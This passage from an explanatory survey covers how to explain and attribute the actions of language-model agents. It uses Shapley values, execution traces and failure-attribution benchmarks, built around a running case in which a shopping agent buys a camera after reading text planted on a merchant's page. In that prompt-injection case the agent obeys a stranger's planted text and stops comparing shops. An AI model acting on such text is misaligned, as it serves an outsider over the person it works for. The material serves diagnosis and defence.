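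History B is harder because someone has to decide what the agent valued and believed. Suppose obeying the page was worth $50 to the agent, and it expected to find the camera for $470 at a familiar shop if it kept searching. Buying here is then worth $110 + $50 = $160, and searching further is worth $130. If the agent could keep searching and still count the page as obeyed, searching would be worth $130 + $50 = $180, which is more than buying here. Under these assumptions, the agent bought here rather than searching in order to obey the page. But a reviewer could also suppose that the agent took the text for an instruction from the woman. In that case, it intended to obey her and was mistaken about who had written the text.

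The definition doesn't determine which model is right. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that what an agent intends depends on the model, down to the choice of variables. In one example they discuss, an agent diverts a runaway trolley into one man to stop it from killing five. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends only to hit him, but if one variable covers both, the agent also intends his death.

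Ward and colleagues found another problem in how the definition treats particular results. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count a result as intended only if it is the best one the agent considers possible. If the agent believes there is a small chance that the merchant will send a better camera by mistake, this rule implies that the agent intends to get the better camera and not the one it ordered. Ward and colleagues drop this requirement and ask which results, in which circumstances, gave the agent its reason to act. Under their version, an agent also can't intend something it believes it can't influence.

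### Does a language-model agent have reasons?

All of this assumes that a shopping agent can be said to believe or want something. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that this was largely a question of prediction. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards a system means treating it as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In Dennett's view, if these predictions are reliably good, that is enough for the system to have beliefs and desires. Someone who takes this stance towards the agent in history A would predict that it would have gone elsewhere if this merchant had raised its price to $520. A common objection is that this standard is too generous, since one can also predict what a thermostat will do by saying that it wants the room to be warm.

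Sceptics think that words like "believes", "knows" and "intends" mislead when applied to language models. Ward and colleagues cite the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who warned against this usage in 2022. A language model produces likely continuations of text, and a person who hears that it "wanted a bargain" may assume that it resembles human shoppers in many other ways. Sceptics can still explain the purchase without mentioning the agent's reasons, by saying that the planted text in the model's input made a purchase at this shop more likely.

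Ward and colleagues take a third position and test the agent's behaviour instead of relying on its inner beliefs. If the agent acts differently once observers guarantee an outcome, they count that outcome as intended. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with the definition based on beliefs and utilities if the agent always finds the best action after any such guarantee and switches only when it gains by switching. No real shopping agent fully meets these conditions, so the test can give evidence of intention but can't prove it.

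Ward and colleagues tried it on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin. The researchers took this as evidence that it had intended to get the user medical attention. In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but continued when the user said "apple".

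A third case shows that the test can go wrong because a change meant only to guarantee an outcome can also change what the agent believes or values. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive. When the user repeated the request, but named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it, the model refused. Read naively, the refusal suggests that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since guaranteeing that outcome changed its behaviour. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may instead not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the new wording may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

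An agent's behaviour can also fail to support a goal that an observer proposes. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) uses an agent's behaviour to estimate how often it reaches a situation where it could fulfil a supposed desire, and how often it then does so. One of the agents it studied never fulfilled one of the desires proposed for it, so citing that desire to explain its actions would have been wrong.

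A reviewer can investigate the camera purchase without settling this dispute. A sceptic and a follower of Dennett could agree on how to test the factual question of whether the planted text made a difference, for example by rerunning the agent. They would disagree about whether to call the text the agent's reason. This disagreement matters more when people assign blame, because saying "the agent chose to obey a stranger" can suggest a disloyalty that the evidence doesn't establish.

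### What an explanation of an action has to do

An explanation should make clear which question it answers and, if the question is contrastive, which alternative the action is being compared with. For example, "The price was within her limit" is a good answer to why the agent was allowed to pay, but a poor answer to why it chose that shop.

An explanation of an action should cite something that made a difference to the action, not just something that would have justified it. In history B, "this was a good offer" could be true without having made a difference to the action. What the explanation cites must also have been available to the agent at the time. A cheaper camera on a page the agent never opened can show that the purchase was poor, but the agent can't have weighed it. When blame is at stake, the explanation should also distinguish the agent's goals and means from side effects.

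Someone other than the agent should be able to check an explanation of the agent's action. For a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, that could mean comparing the explanation with the stored goals and conditions. For a language-model agent, the reasoning text alone isn't enough, because the stated reason may not be the one that led to the action.

An explanation also has to suit the person who asked for it. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) draws on the social sciences for three requirements: explanations should be contrastive, selective and social. "Social" here means that they take account of what the listener already believes. The woman may need one sentence about the planted text, while an investigator may want the page itself and the agent's next action. But a selective explanation can leave out the fact that matters, as the one about tossing the pancake did.

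More trust is not a reliable sign that an explanation has met these criteria. Higher trust was a good result in Winikoff's study because the robot and the drone were trustworthy, but in history B a good explanation should make the woman trust her shopping assistant less.

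## Shapley values computed on the agent instead of the payment

SHAP values for the camera payment describe the issuer's scoring model, but the Shapley formula can also be applied to the shopping agent. The agent's operator could choose players from the agent's run, such as the passages of text it read, and divide among them a number that describes what the agent did. In history B, one of those passages is the planted text, so an attribution could identify it even though the issuer never received it.

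Researchers have tried several versions of this.

| Players | Quantity they share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the agent's current state | Probability of the action it took | What made the agent likely to do this? |
| The same | Result the agent can expect from here | What information helped it do well? |
| The same | A forecast of that result | What makes a good result look likely? |
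| Passages of a prompt | Similarity to the original response | Which text shaped the response? |
| Tools | The same | Which tools shaped the response? |
| Modules of one agent | Success rate on a set of tasks | Which modules make the agent better? |
| Cooperating agents | Score of their joint result | Who contributed to it? |

### An action, its result and a forecast

The top three rows come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent's state is often a fixed list of features, much like a transaction record. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) argue that earlier work often confused the three questions, and they use a small example to show how far the answers can differ.

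A self-driving car follows road signs that give a direction and a distance. The sign at the first junction points right and shows 10 miles, and the car turns right. The sign at the second points left and shows 2 miles, and the car turns left and arrives. The car loses one point for each turn and gains ten for arriving, so its expected score is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would have led to the destination by an equally long route.

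The players are the direction and the distance on the first sign. Beechey and colleagues use the conditional approach, so when part of the sign is hidden, they average over the junctions the car visits where the sign's visible part is the same.

| Visible part of the first sign | Probability of turning right | Expected result | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Direction | 1 | 8 | 8 |
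| Distance | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Shapley value of each feature | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

Either feature alone identifies the junction, so each gets half of the 0.5 rise in the probability of turning right. Neither feature affects the result, because the two routes are the same length. The forecast falls because someone who didn't know which junction the car had reached would predict 8.5, the average of 8 and 9.

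The difference between explaining the result and explaining the forecast is clearer in a game of noughts and crosses where an agent faces a perfect opponent and has to block a line on its next move. If the agent plays well, every position leads to a draw, so no square changes the forecast and every square gets a value of zero. In the explanation of the result, the opponent's two squares get the largest values, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block and lose.

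In history B, the planted text could likewise have a large effect on the purchase and none on how well the woman does, if this merchant had the best offer anyway. A reviewer asking why the agent bought from this merchant needs the attribution for the action. *Counterfactual Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to explaining why an agent chose one action over another by comparing how features contribute to different actions.

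These values also depend on how a feature is hidden. If the car uses only the direction and guesses when the direction is hidden, the direction gets 0.5 and the distance gets zero. The interventional approach gives this result too, but Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional one because it avoids impossible signs, such as a right arrow with 2 miles. Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation. They describe a 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as close to the limit. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore trains models to estimate the values.

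### When an important feature turns out not to matter much

In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024) checked whether SHAP finds the inputs that an agent needs to do well. They used six simulated tasks, such as landing a spacecraft or making a robot walk. For each task, they ranked the agent's inputs by their average absolute SHAP value for its actions. They then hid one input at a time by fixing it at its average and ran the agent 100 more times. If hiding the highly ranked inputs lowers the reward most, the correlation between SHAP value and reward should be close to −1.

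The correlation was −0.909 for a swimming robot, −0.829 for the spacecraft, and between −0.53 and −0.69 for three robots that walk or run. For a one-legged hopping robot it was −0.036, or almost no relationship. Hiding any single input made the hopper fail, whether that input's SHAP value was large or small. But when the researchers trained new hoppers without one of the inputs, most scored around 3,000 or more, compared with about 3,660 for the original. A trained agent can therefore depend on an input that the task doesn't require.

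The SHAP values explained the hopper's actions, while the test measured results, and the road signs show that an input can matter differently to each. The weak correlation therefore doesn't prove that SHAP was wrong about the actions. But an input with a low SHAP value for an action may still be important to what happens later, because a slightly wrong movement can make a robot fall over and it can't recover. Hiding several inputs together also often caused a complete breakdown, even when hiding each one alone had done little harm.

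Five background records were enough for reasonably accurate SHAP values, and choosing representative records by clustering worked better than drawing them at random. Engelhardt and colleagues also warn against misreading changes over time. One of the swimmer's inputs had a large positive SHAP value that soon became a large negative one. The sign changed because the movement had reversed, but the input was just as important in both directions.

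### Passages of a prompt

A language-model agent has no fixed list of features, because its state is mostly text. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) uses the words of a prompt, or longer passages, as the players. It runs the model on the full prompt, then again with each player deleted in turn, and then with a random sample of other subsets deleted. Each time, it measures how similar the new response is to the original in the words it uses. A player's score is the average similarity when it is in the prompt minus the average similarity when it is deleted.

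This differs slightly from the Shapley formula because it doesn't weight subsets by size. Applied to every subset, it would give the Banzhaf value, a related measure whose shares need not add up to the total. Horovicz and Goldshmidt rescale the scores at the end, but that doesn't turn them into Shapley values.

The TokenSHAP paper tested its method by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether they scored lower than the real ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when a language model judged the importance of each word, and 0.017 when the scores were random numbers. Random scores should produce a gap close to zero, so the test seems to have been noisy, and TokenSHAP's lead is less impressive than it looks. In a second test, sampling extra subsets of the prompt clearly helped only when the sample covered at least 40% of all possible subsets, which means about 400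 runs for a prompt with ten passages and about 420,000 for one with twenty.

Similarity between responses is also a poor measure of a purchase, because "I bought the camera from shop A" and "I bought the camera from shop B" are nearly the same sentence but describe different purchases. For the camera payment, it is better to divide the probability that the agent buys immediately after opening the merchant's page. The figures below for history B are invented.

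| Passages the agent can read | Probability of buying at once |
|---|---|
| Instruction and product description | 0.30 |
| Product description and planted text | 0.30 |
| Instruction, product description and planted text | 0.90 |
| Any other combination | 0 |

The Shapley values are 0.40 for the product description and 0.25 each for the instruction and the planted text. In history A, which has no planted text, the values are 0.15 each for the product description and the instruction. These values therefore distinguish the histories, which SHAP values for the payment record could not do.

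The ranking could still mislead a reviewer. The ordinary product description ranks first because the agent can't buy a camera it hasn't seen. But a reviewer would normally take the description and the woman's instruction as given and ask how much the planted text added, which is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. A baseline containing those two passages gives this answer, but somebody has to decide that they belong in the baseline and the planted text doesn't.

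Even this small example takes a lot of computing. An agent may act differently each time it runs, so estimating a probability of 0.30 to within ten percentage points takes about 80 runs, or about 640 for eight combinations. Every run also needs a saved copy of the merchant's page and a checkout that doesn't spend real money.

### Tools

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) applies a similar procedure to an agent's tools. It removes some of the tools, runs the agent again, and uses language model embeddings to compare the meaning of the new response with that of the original. With eight tools and the paper's sampling rate, this takes about 130 runs, instead of the 256 needed to test every combination. At the same rate, 20 tools would take about 524,000 runs.

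The tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on arithmetic, share prices and Wikipedia lookups. When Horovicz added four irrelevant tools, the expected tool scored 0.53 on average and the irrelevant ones 0.07. The expected tool scored highest for six of seven prompts. Removing the highest-scoring tool reduced the response's similarity to the original by 0.67, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool. This last test is partly circular, because the scores already include the effect of removing each tool, measured in the same way. Attribution was also easy, because each question had one obvious tool, which a log of the agent's calls would probably have revealed.

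A tool score would explain little about why the shopping agent chose this merchant. The agent can't buy anything without its browser and checkout tool, so both would probably score highly in history A and history B. Horovicz acknowledges that the method analyzes single prompts and doesn't account for the order in which an agent calls its tools.

### When every module is necessary

Zhu and colleagues argue that SHAP breaks down when the players are an agent's modules. In their example pipeline, perception, planning, reasoning and tool use depend on one another. Without perception, the later modules have nothing to work on. They conclude that most subsets of modules are either undefined or certain to fail. They base this argument on how agents are built and don't test it.

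A subset of modules that is certain to fail has a value of zero, so the calculation can still include it. An undefined subset is harder to handle, but a developer could fill in a substitute module, much as SHAP fills in substitute values for missing fields. The objection therefore doesn't show that Shapley values for modules are impossible to compute.

A simple example raises serious doubt about whether Shapley values computed on an agent's modules are useful. Suppose a shopping agent has three modules: a reader that extracts text from web pages, a planner that decides what to do next, and a buyer that completes the checkout. A good purchase is worth 1 and needs all three. Whichever module joins last adds 1, and the others add nothing. Each module comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/3.

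Suppose the planner fails. The shares are still 1/3 each, as they would be if the reader or the buyer had failed, because the calculation depends only on which modules the design needs. The reviewer could instead divide the value of the failed run, but then the full set of modules and every smaller set are worth zero, so each module gets zero. In both cases the Shapley value exists and is unique, but it doesn't show which module failed.

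### Swapping in a reference module

A developer can replace modules instead of removing them. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) start with an agent that uses Llama 3 8B, a small open model, for its planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. They swap in another model for every combination of modules, which makes 16 versions, and measure how often each succeeds. Every version has all four modules and can run, so no subset is undefined.

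On 110 online shopping tasks, replacing all four modules with GPT-4o-mini raised the success rate from 26.3% to 37.4%. Planning contributed 7.1 percentage points and action 6.8, while reasoning contributed −2.5 and reflection −0.3. A negative value means swapping in the new module lowered the success rate on average. Yang and colleagues also used the Shapley values to combine modules from different models, and the best combination reached 43.3%. These results are useful for designing an agent, but they are averages over many tasks and don't explain any single purchase.

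To look for the fault in one failed run, the developer could start from the faulty agent and swap in modules known to work. The table gives 1 if the agent then makes a good purchase and 0 if it doesn't.

| Modules replaced | Only the planner is faulty | Either repair is enough | Both repairs are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reader | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Planner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reader and planner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
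| Reader's Shapley value | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Planner's Shapley value | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Replacing the buyer never helps, so its Shapley value is zero. If only the planner is faulty, the Shapley values now identify it. History B is more like the middle case. A reader that removed instructions aimed at shopping assistants would have prevented the problem, and so would a planner that ignored them. The reader and planner each get 1/2, but they would get the same values if both repairs were needed. A developer would want to know whether one repair is enough, and the success or failure of each version shows this directly.

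The method also depends on a good reference module. If the replacement planner would follow the planted text too, swapping it in changes nothing, and the faulty planner gets a Shapley value of zero. Yang and colleagues checked how much their starting model mattered by using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Llama 3 8B on a robot task. The Shapley values changed, and the order stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs of tested models for reasoning but only 58.3% for reflection. Two unrelated rankings would agree on about half the pairs. The number of agent versions to test doubles with each module, so an agent with ten modules has 1,024, and each needs enough runs to average out chance.

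### Following the order of the steps

Another possible reply is to leave out orders that could never happen. If the reader always runs before the planner, and the planner before the buyer, the calculation could use only that order. This distinguishes two cases that the Shapley value treats alike: the reader gets the full 1 when either repair is enough, and the planner gets it when both are needed.

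Fixing the order of the modules violates the symmetry axiom. If repairing either the reader or the planner would be enough, the reader gets all the credit because it comes first. If modules are instead removed from a working agent, the buyer gets all the credit because it comes last. Shopping agents also work in a loop, so the reader runs again after the planner has chosen another page. A fixed order exists only if each step is treated as a separate player, which means many more players.

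Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, track order differently and need only one run. Their players are cooperating agents. A language model traces each scored part of the final answer back to its source messages in the run. The method then identifies which groups of agents were sufficient to produce that part and divides its score among the agents with the Shapley formula.

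In one example, agent B supplies the key evidence and agent E writes the answer from it. Agent C also rewrites the evidence, but E's answer doesn't need the rewritten version. B and E therefore each get half the credit, and C gets none. In a test with three agents answering medical questions, the method used 85.7% fewer model calls than running every subset of agents. Its rankings agreed fairly well with those from ordinary Shapley values, with a rank correlation of 0.814.

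The saving comes from relying on a language model to identify which message led to which. Jiang and colleagues tested some of these judgments and found that different models gave similar results, but they don't claim there is one correct way to trace a run. They also found that some agents contributed little to the answer but did great damage when they failed. The credit an agent gets for a good result is therefore a poor measure of its blame for a bad one.

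Developers who only want to train a team of agents can use a cruder measure. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) calls it intractable to estimate every agent's credit in full, and instead measures how much the score falls when one worker agent is removed. If three workers are all necessary, each gets credit for the whole success, so their credits add up to three times what the team achieved. If either of two workers could have done the job alone, removing one changes nothing, so both get zero credit.

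### From one choice to a whole run

Beechey and colleagues calculate how a feature affects an agent's result by hiding the feature only in the state they are explaining. In every other state, the agent sees everything as usual. This gives the Shapley value a precise meaning but limits the explanation to one choice.

In history B, the agent makes at least two choices that matter. It stops comparing shops after reading the merchant's page, and later it pays. Suppose that at the checkout its basket holds a suitable camera for $480, and it would pay whether or not it could still see the planted text. An attribution for the payment step would correctly give the planted text zero, but this would be badly misleading about the whole run, because without the text the agent might have continued to another shop and never reached this checkout.

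Adding up the attributions from all the steps wouldn't solve this. The planted text's 0.25 at the earlier choice is a share of the probability of buying at once, while its zero at the checkout is a share of the probability of paying once the basket is full. Neither number measures how the first choice led to the second. Zhu and colleagues likewise argue that one can explain why an agent chose each action and still not know why the whole run failed.

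A developer could treat every observation in the run as a player, but 20 observations have more than a million subsets to test. Deleting an early observation also changes which later ones make sense, because an agent that never read the search results would have no reason to open the pages it found through them. Shapley values can show how strongly the planted text influenced the decision to stop comparing if someone already knows to examine that decision, but they don't show how it led to the payment.

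## Execution traces and locating the step that went wrong

A trace is the stored log of an agent's run. If it is complete, a reviewer can follow the planted text from the page the agent read to the payment it made, which Shapley values don't allow. The reviewer reconstructs the steps, links each action to the information the agent had at the time, checks the actions against rules, and marks the earliest error that decided the outcome.

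*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark built from unusually full traces. Each trace stores the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code. For every step, it also stores which component acted, everything it received, what it produced, and the raw log of any tool call, including the arguments, the result and whether the call succeeded.

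### The trace of history B

Suppose the operator of the shopping assistant has a full trace of history B and three rules: the agent must spend less than $500, compare all the shops it finds before buying, and take instructions only from its principal.

| Step | What the agent had in front of it | What it did | Check against the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The woman's instruction | Searched for cameras and found six shops | Passes |
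| 2 | The list of shops | Opened one shop's page, which offered a camera for $495 | Passes |
| 3 | The list and the $495 offer | Opened this merchant's page | Passes |
| 4 | All of that, a $480 offer and the planted text | Put the $480 camera in the basket with four shops unopened | Breaks the comparison rule and perhaps the rule about instructions |
| 5 | The basket | Paid $480 | Passes |

Opening the merchant's page at step 3 was not a mistake, because the agent couldn't know what the page contained. Only step 5 reaches the issuer, and nothing is wrong with that step on its own. In history A, the trace would show that the agent opened six pages before it put anything in the basket, so a reviewer with the trace could tell the two histories apart.

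It is harder to establish that the agent broke the rule about instructions. The agent read the planted text and then stopped comparing, but it might have stopped because $480 looked like a good price. The trace may include the agent's reasoning text from step 4, but the reason given there may not be why it stopped.

The reviewer also has to decide what counts as a failure. A reviewer who cares only about what the woman received would find no decisive error if this merchant had the best offer anyway, but one who cares about who directed the agent would mark step 4 as the decisive error whatever the other shops charged.

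### A checklist for a judge model

Chaduvula and colleagues propose keeping this kind of explanation in a Minimal Explanation Packet, which has three parts. The first is the explanation, such as "the agent stopped comparing after it read text aimed at shopping assistants". The second is the evidence and context, which here includes the woman's instruction, the saved page, and the tool calls and their results. The third is a set of signals about whether to trust the explanation, such as the result of a checklist or of replaying the run. A packet can also hold a SHAP explanation, with the model's input as context and a test of how stable the attributions are as the signal.

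In their first experiment, they trained two models to recognise job advertisements for IT work, changed the inputs slightly and checked whether the most important words stayed in the same order. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.86 for a logistic regression on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network, so even in ordinary prediction the stability of the explanation depended on the model.

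In the second experiment, an agent running on OpenAI's o4-mini attempted 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight. Another agent, running on GPT-4.1, attempted 33 web research tasks from the AssistantBench benchmark. A judge model, GPT-5, read the traces through Docent, a tool for analysing agent transcripts. It marked six checklist items as satisfied or violated for each run, without access to the run's result.

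The table gives the share of airline runs with each violation. Its last column comes from the third experiment.

| Checklist item | Violated in failed runs | Violated in successful runs | Average absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps track of the current state | 52.6% | 19.4% | 0.422 |
| Acts in line with the goal | 63.2% | 41.9% | 0.473 |
| Sticks to a coherent plan | 21.1% | 12.9% | 0.090 |
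| Notices errors and recovers | 68.4% | 67.7% | 0.115 |
| Chooses the right tool | 26.3% | 29.0% | 0.122 |
| Uses tools correctly | 31.6% | 45.2% | 0.415 |

State tracking had the largest gap in success rate. Runs in which the agent violated this item, for instance by relying on a constraint that no longer applied, succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without such a violation. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs than in failed ones. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that it often reflects minor errors from which an agent can recover.

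In the third experiment, they reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no answers, one per checklist item, and trained a logistic regression to predict success from them. They then used SHAP to rank the items by influence on the prediction. The ranking looks sensible overall, but it doesn't locate the fault in any particular run. It also places correct tool use third without showing that violations of that item were associated with success, because averaging absolute SHAP values discards their direction.

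### How much the experiments establish

These percentages are uncertain because they come from only 50 airline runs. The published fractions fit 19 failures and 31 successes, with state-tracking violations in 10 of the failures and 6 of the successes. If the violations were unrelated to the outcome, a gap at least this uneven would appear about 3% of the time. But the checklist has six items, and the chance that at least one of six unrelated items would show such a gap is about 15%. The paper's table of runs also differs from these counts, listing 22 failures and 28 successes, and the paper doesn't explain why.

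AssistantBench adds little evidence, because only two of its 33 runs succeeded. The judge found a wrong choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failures (48.4%) and in neither success, and Chaduvula and colleagues call this a decisive kind of mistake. But if the 15 runs with the mistake were distributed at random among the 33, there would still be a 29% chance that neither success contained it.

The comparison with SHAP is also weaker than it sounds, because Chaduvula and colleagues never applied SHAP to the agent. They applied it to a separate model that predicted success from the judge's answers. Those answers don't include the step at which anything happened, so SHAP could not have located a faulty step from them. In the abstract on their project page, they write that attribution methods "fail to diagnose execution-level failures", but they argue for this claim more than they test it.

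The claim may well be right, but a fair test would compute attributions for the agent's own choices, have the judge read the same runs, and compare the steps each method picked with steps that people had marked. The paper also doesn't compare the judge's answers with human labels, so it does not show how often the judge finds the right fault. Even a judge that made no mistakes would be an imperfect guide to failure here, because 6 of the 16 runs with a state-tracking violation succeeded and 9 of the 19 failures had no such violation.

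### What counts as the decisive error

Researchers who do compare automated methods with human labels mostly use a benchmark called Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if a run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let *τ*⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with a correct action in place of the mistake at step *t*, and with later steps adjusted to follow from it. The mistake at step *t* is decisive if

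*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

and if several mistakes qualify, the benchmark uses the earliest.

The three experts who labelled the runs read the logs and judged what would have happened, instead of performing the experiment that the definition describes. This took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before the three discussed them.

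TraceElephant uses a different rule. If a later component is supposed to catch a mistake and misses it, Chen and colleagues mark the missed check as the decisive error, because the run could still have recovered until then. Suppose the shopping assistant has a module that reviews every basket before the agent pays. In history B, the planner obeys the planted text and the reviewing module lets the purchase through. Who&When would attribute the decisive error to the planner, while TraceElephant would attribute it to the reviewing module. A method trained on one benchmark could therefore score lower on the other for a reasonable answer.

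Many failures also contain more than one error. *CatchBench* (2026) mentions a collection of 148 traces in which people found 841 errors, almost six per trace. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) therefore labels every step that contributed to a failure. For example, if an agent repeats a failed search, each repetition is labeled.

Other failures have no decisive error. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied 596 failed runs on simulated airline and retail tasks, from the same family of tests as Chaduvula and colleagues' airline runs. They replayed each run, looking for an action after which the correct sequence of actions could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 runs (11%) contained one. The share was nearly 40% for airline tasks and about 2% for retail. In most of the other runs, the goal was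 still achievable when the agent gave up, often by handing the customer over to a person.

### How often automated methods are right

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model, mainly GPT-4o, as the judge. The model read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was the best method for naming the responsible agent and was right 53.5% of the time. Reading step by step was the best for naming the step, with an accuracy of 14.2%.

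Methods have improved a lot since then. Who&When has a set of short runs, with about nine steps on average, and a set of long runs, with about 50 steps and sometimes as many as 130. The table gives the best published figure for each set, so the numbers in one row may come from different models or settings.

| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
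| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o (2025) | 54.3% | 25.5% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| FALAT (June 2026) | 68.0% | 46.0% | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| SOAP (October 2026) | – | 47.6% | – | 34.5% |
| Frontier models, asked directly (October 2026) | 66.7% | 52.4% | 82.1% | 39.3% |

*FALAT* (2026) searches backwards along the dependencies between steps. The last row comes from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which simply asked five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic to name the step that went wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the short runs and Opus 4.8 on the long ones.

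The best methods now find the exact step in about half of the short runs and two-fifths of the long ones. The ranking of the 2026 methods is unreliable because they were tested on different subsets of the data. The scores reported by Zheng and colleagues are consistent only with a test set of 63 short and 28 long runs. Their 39.3% on the long runs is therefore 11 correct out of 28, and with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be between 24% and 58%.

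The scores for naming the faulty agent are higher, but they are less useful for a purchase. If the shopping assistant is a single agent, there is only one agent to name. The equivalent task would be to name the faulty module. TraceElephant requires this for one of its three systems, a single programming agent, and the best method was right 64% of the time.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the exact step that went wrong is hard to find partly because the agent then works from a corrupted situation, and its later steps can look worse than the error itself. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 takes the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent's attempts to recover in the following steps also go wrong. A judge that looks for the most obviously bad step will pick one of those attempts.

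The proposed method, SOAP, gives each step an error score by comparing a language model's internal representation of it with those of steps from other failed runs. It then passes part of each step's score back to the earlier steps it appears to depend on, based on the model's attention. With one small model, this second stage raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the short runs, but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on the long runs. In history B, a step-by-step judge might likewise flag the payment, because it was a night-time purchase from an unfamiliar shop, even though the error came one step earlier.

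A language model's internal activations may also contain more information about the error than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen 7B, a small open model. The classifier picked the right step in 47.6% of short runs, compared with 12.7% when they asked the model directly. They interpret the gap as information that the model has but doesn't output. However, only the classifier had learned from labelled failures, so part of the gap could come from patterns in the labels, such as where in a run the marked step tends to fall.

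Such patterns can be strong. In the data that Naagarajan and Streif studied, always naming the last step, without reading the trace, gave the right answer between 67% and 96% of the time. When an agent gives up, the convention is to mark the point where it did so, usually at the end. On the failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step, the same rule did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that ignores the trace. None of the methods they tested beat that rule on runs where the agent gave up, though several published systems clearly did on other data.

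A method that often misses the exact step can still help a person decide where to start reading. On the long runs, Zhang and colleagues' best method came within five steps of the marked error 43% of the time. Their three methods were also better at describing many runs together than at explaining one, and all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall. That could help an operator decide which part of its system to repair, but it would not help someone disputing a single $480 payment.

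### Reading a finished trace does not establish a cause

Most of these methods read a trace after the run has ended. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that a judge who only reads the trace can't tell a cause of failure from something that often accompanies it. For example, state-tracking violations may be more common in failed airline runs because difficult tasks produce both the violations and the failures. Preventing the violations might then save fewer runs than the 36-point gap suggests.

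ActBench, a collection of attacks on AI agents, provides a more striking example. Of the successful attacks that could be classified, 84.9% reached the agent through a response from an external service rather than, say, a local file. This doesn't show that service responses are especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the classified test tasks delivered the attack that way. Adjusting for the kind of attack and behaviour left no clear difference in either direction. A fraud team could similarly be wrong to blame product pages because nearly every disputed agent purchase followed a visit to one, when nearly every undisputed purchase did too.

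Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history to change only that thing, continue the run from the same point and see what happens. Who&When Pro, a successor to Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, creates its labels in a similar way. It replays the beginning of a recorded run, inserts a single error and lets the agent continue. This gives 12,326 runs in which the position of the error is certain. A method that finds inserted errors may not find the ones agents make by themselves, which may be subtler.

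### Missing logs

An explanation based on a trace is limited by what the log records. Who&When stores what each agent wrote but not the prompts and messages it received. Chen and colleagues examined the 184 failures and judged that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably find the cause from such a log. They then used a judge that could search TraceElephant's traces to measure the effect of missing information.

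| What the judge could see | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| The full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No information about the system's design and setup | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the steps | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Finding the step suffers most, probably because whether an action was a mistake often depends on what the agent had just read. A log of history B without inputs would show that the agent opened a page and bought a camera. Without the planted text, step 4 would look like a quick decision about a good price. Visiting the page later might not help, because the merchant could have changed it. The operator would need to have saved the page as the agent received it.

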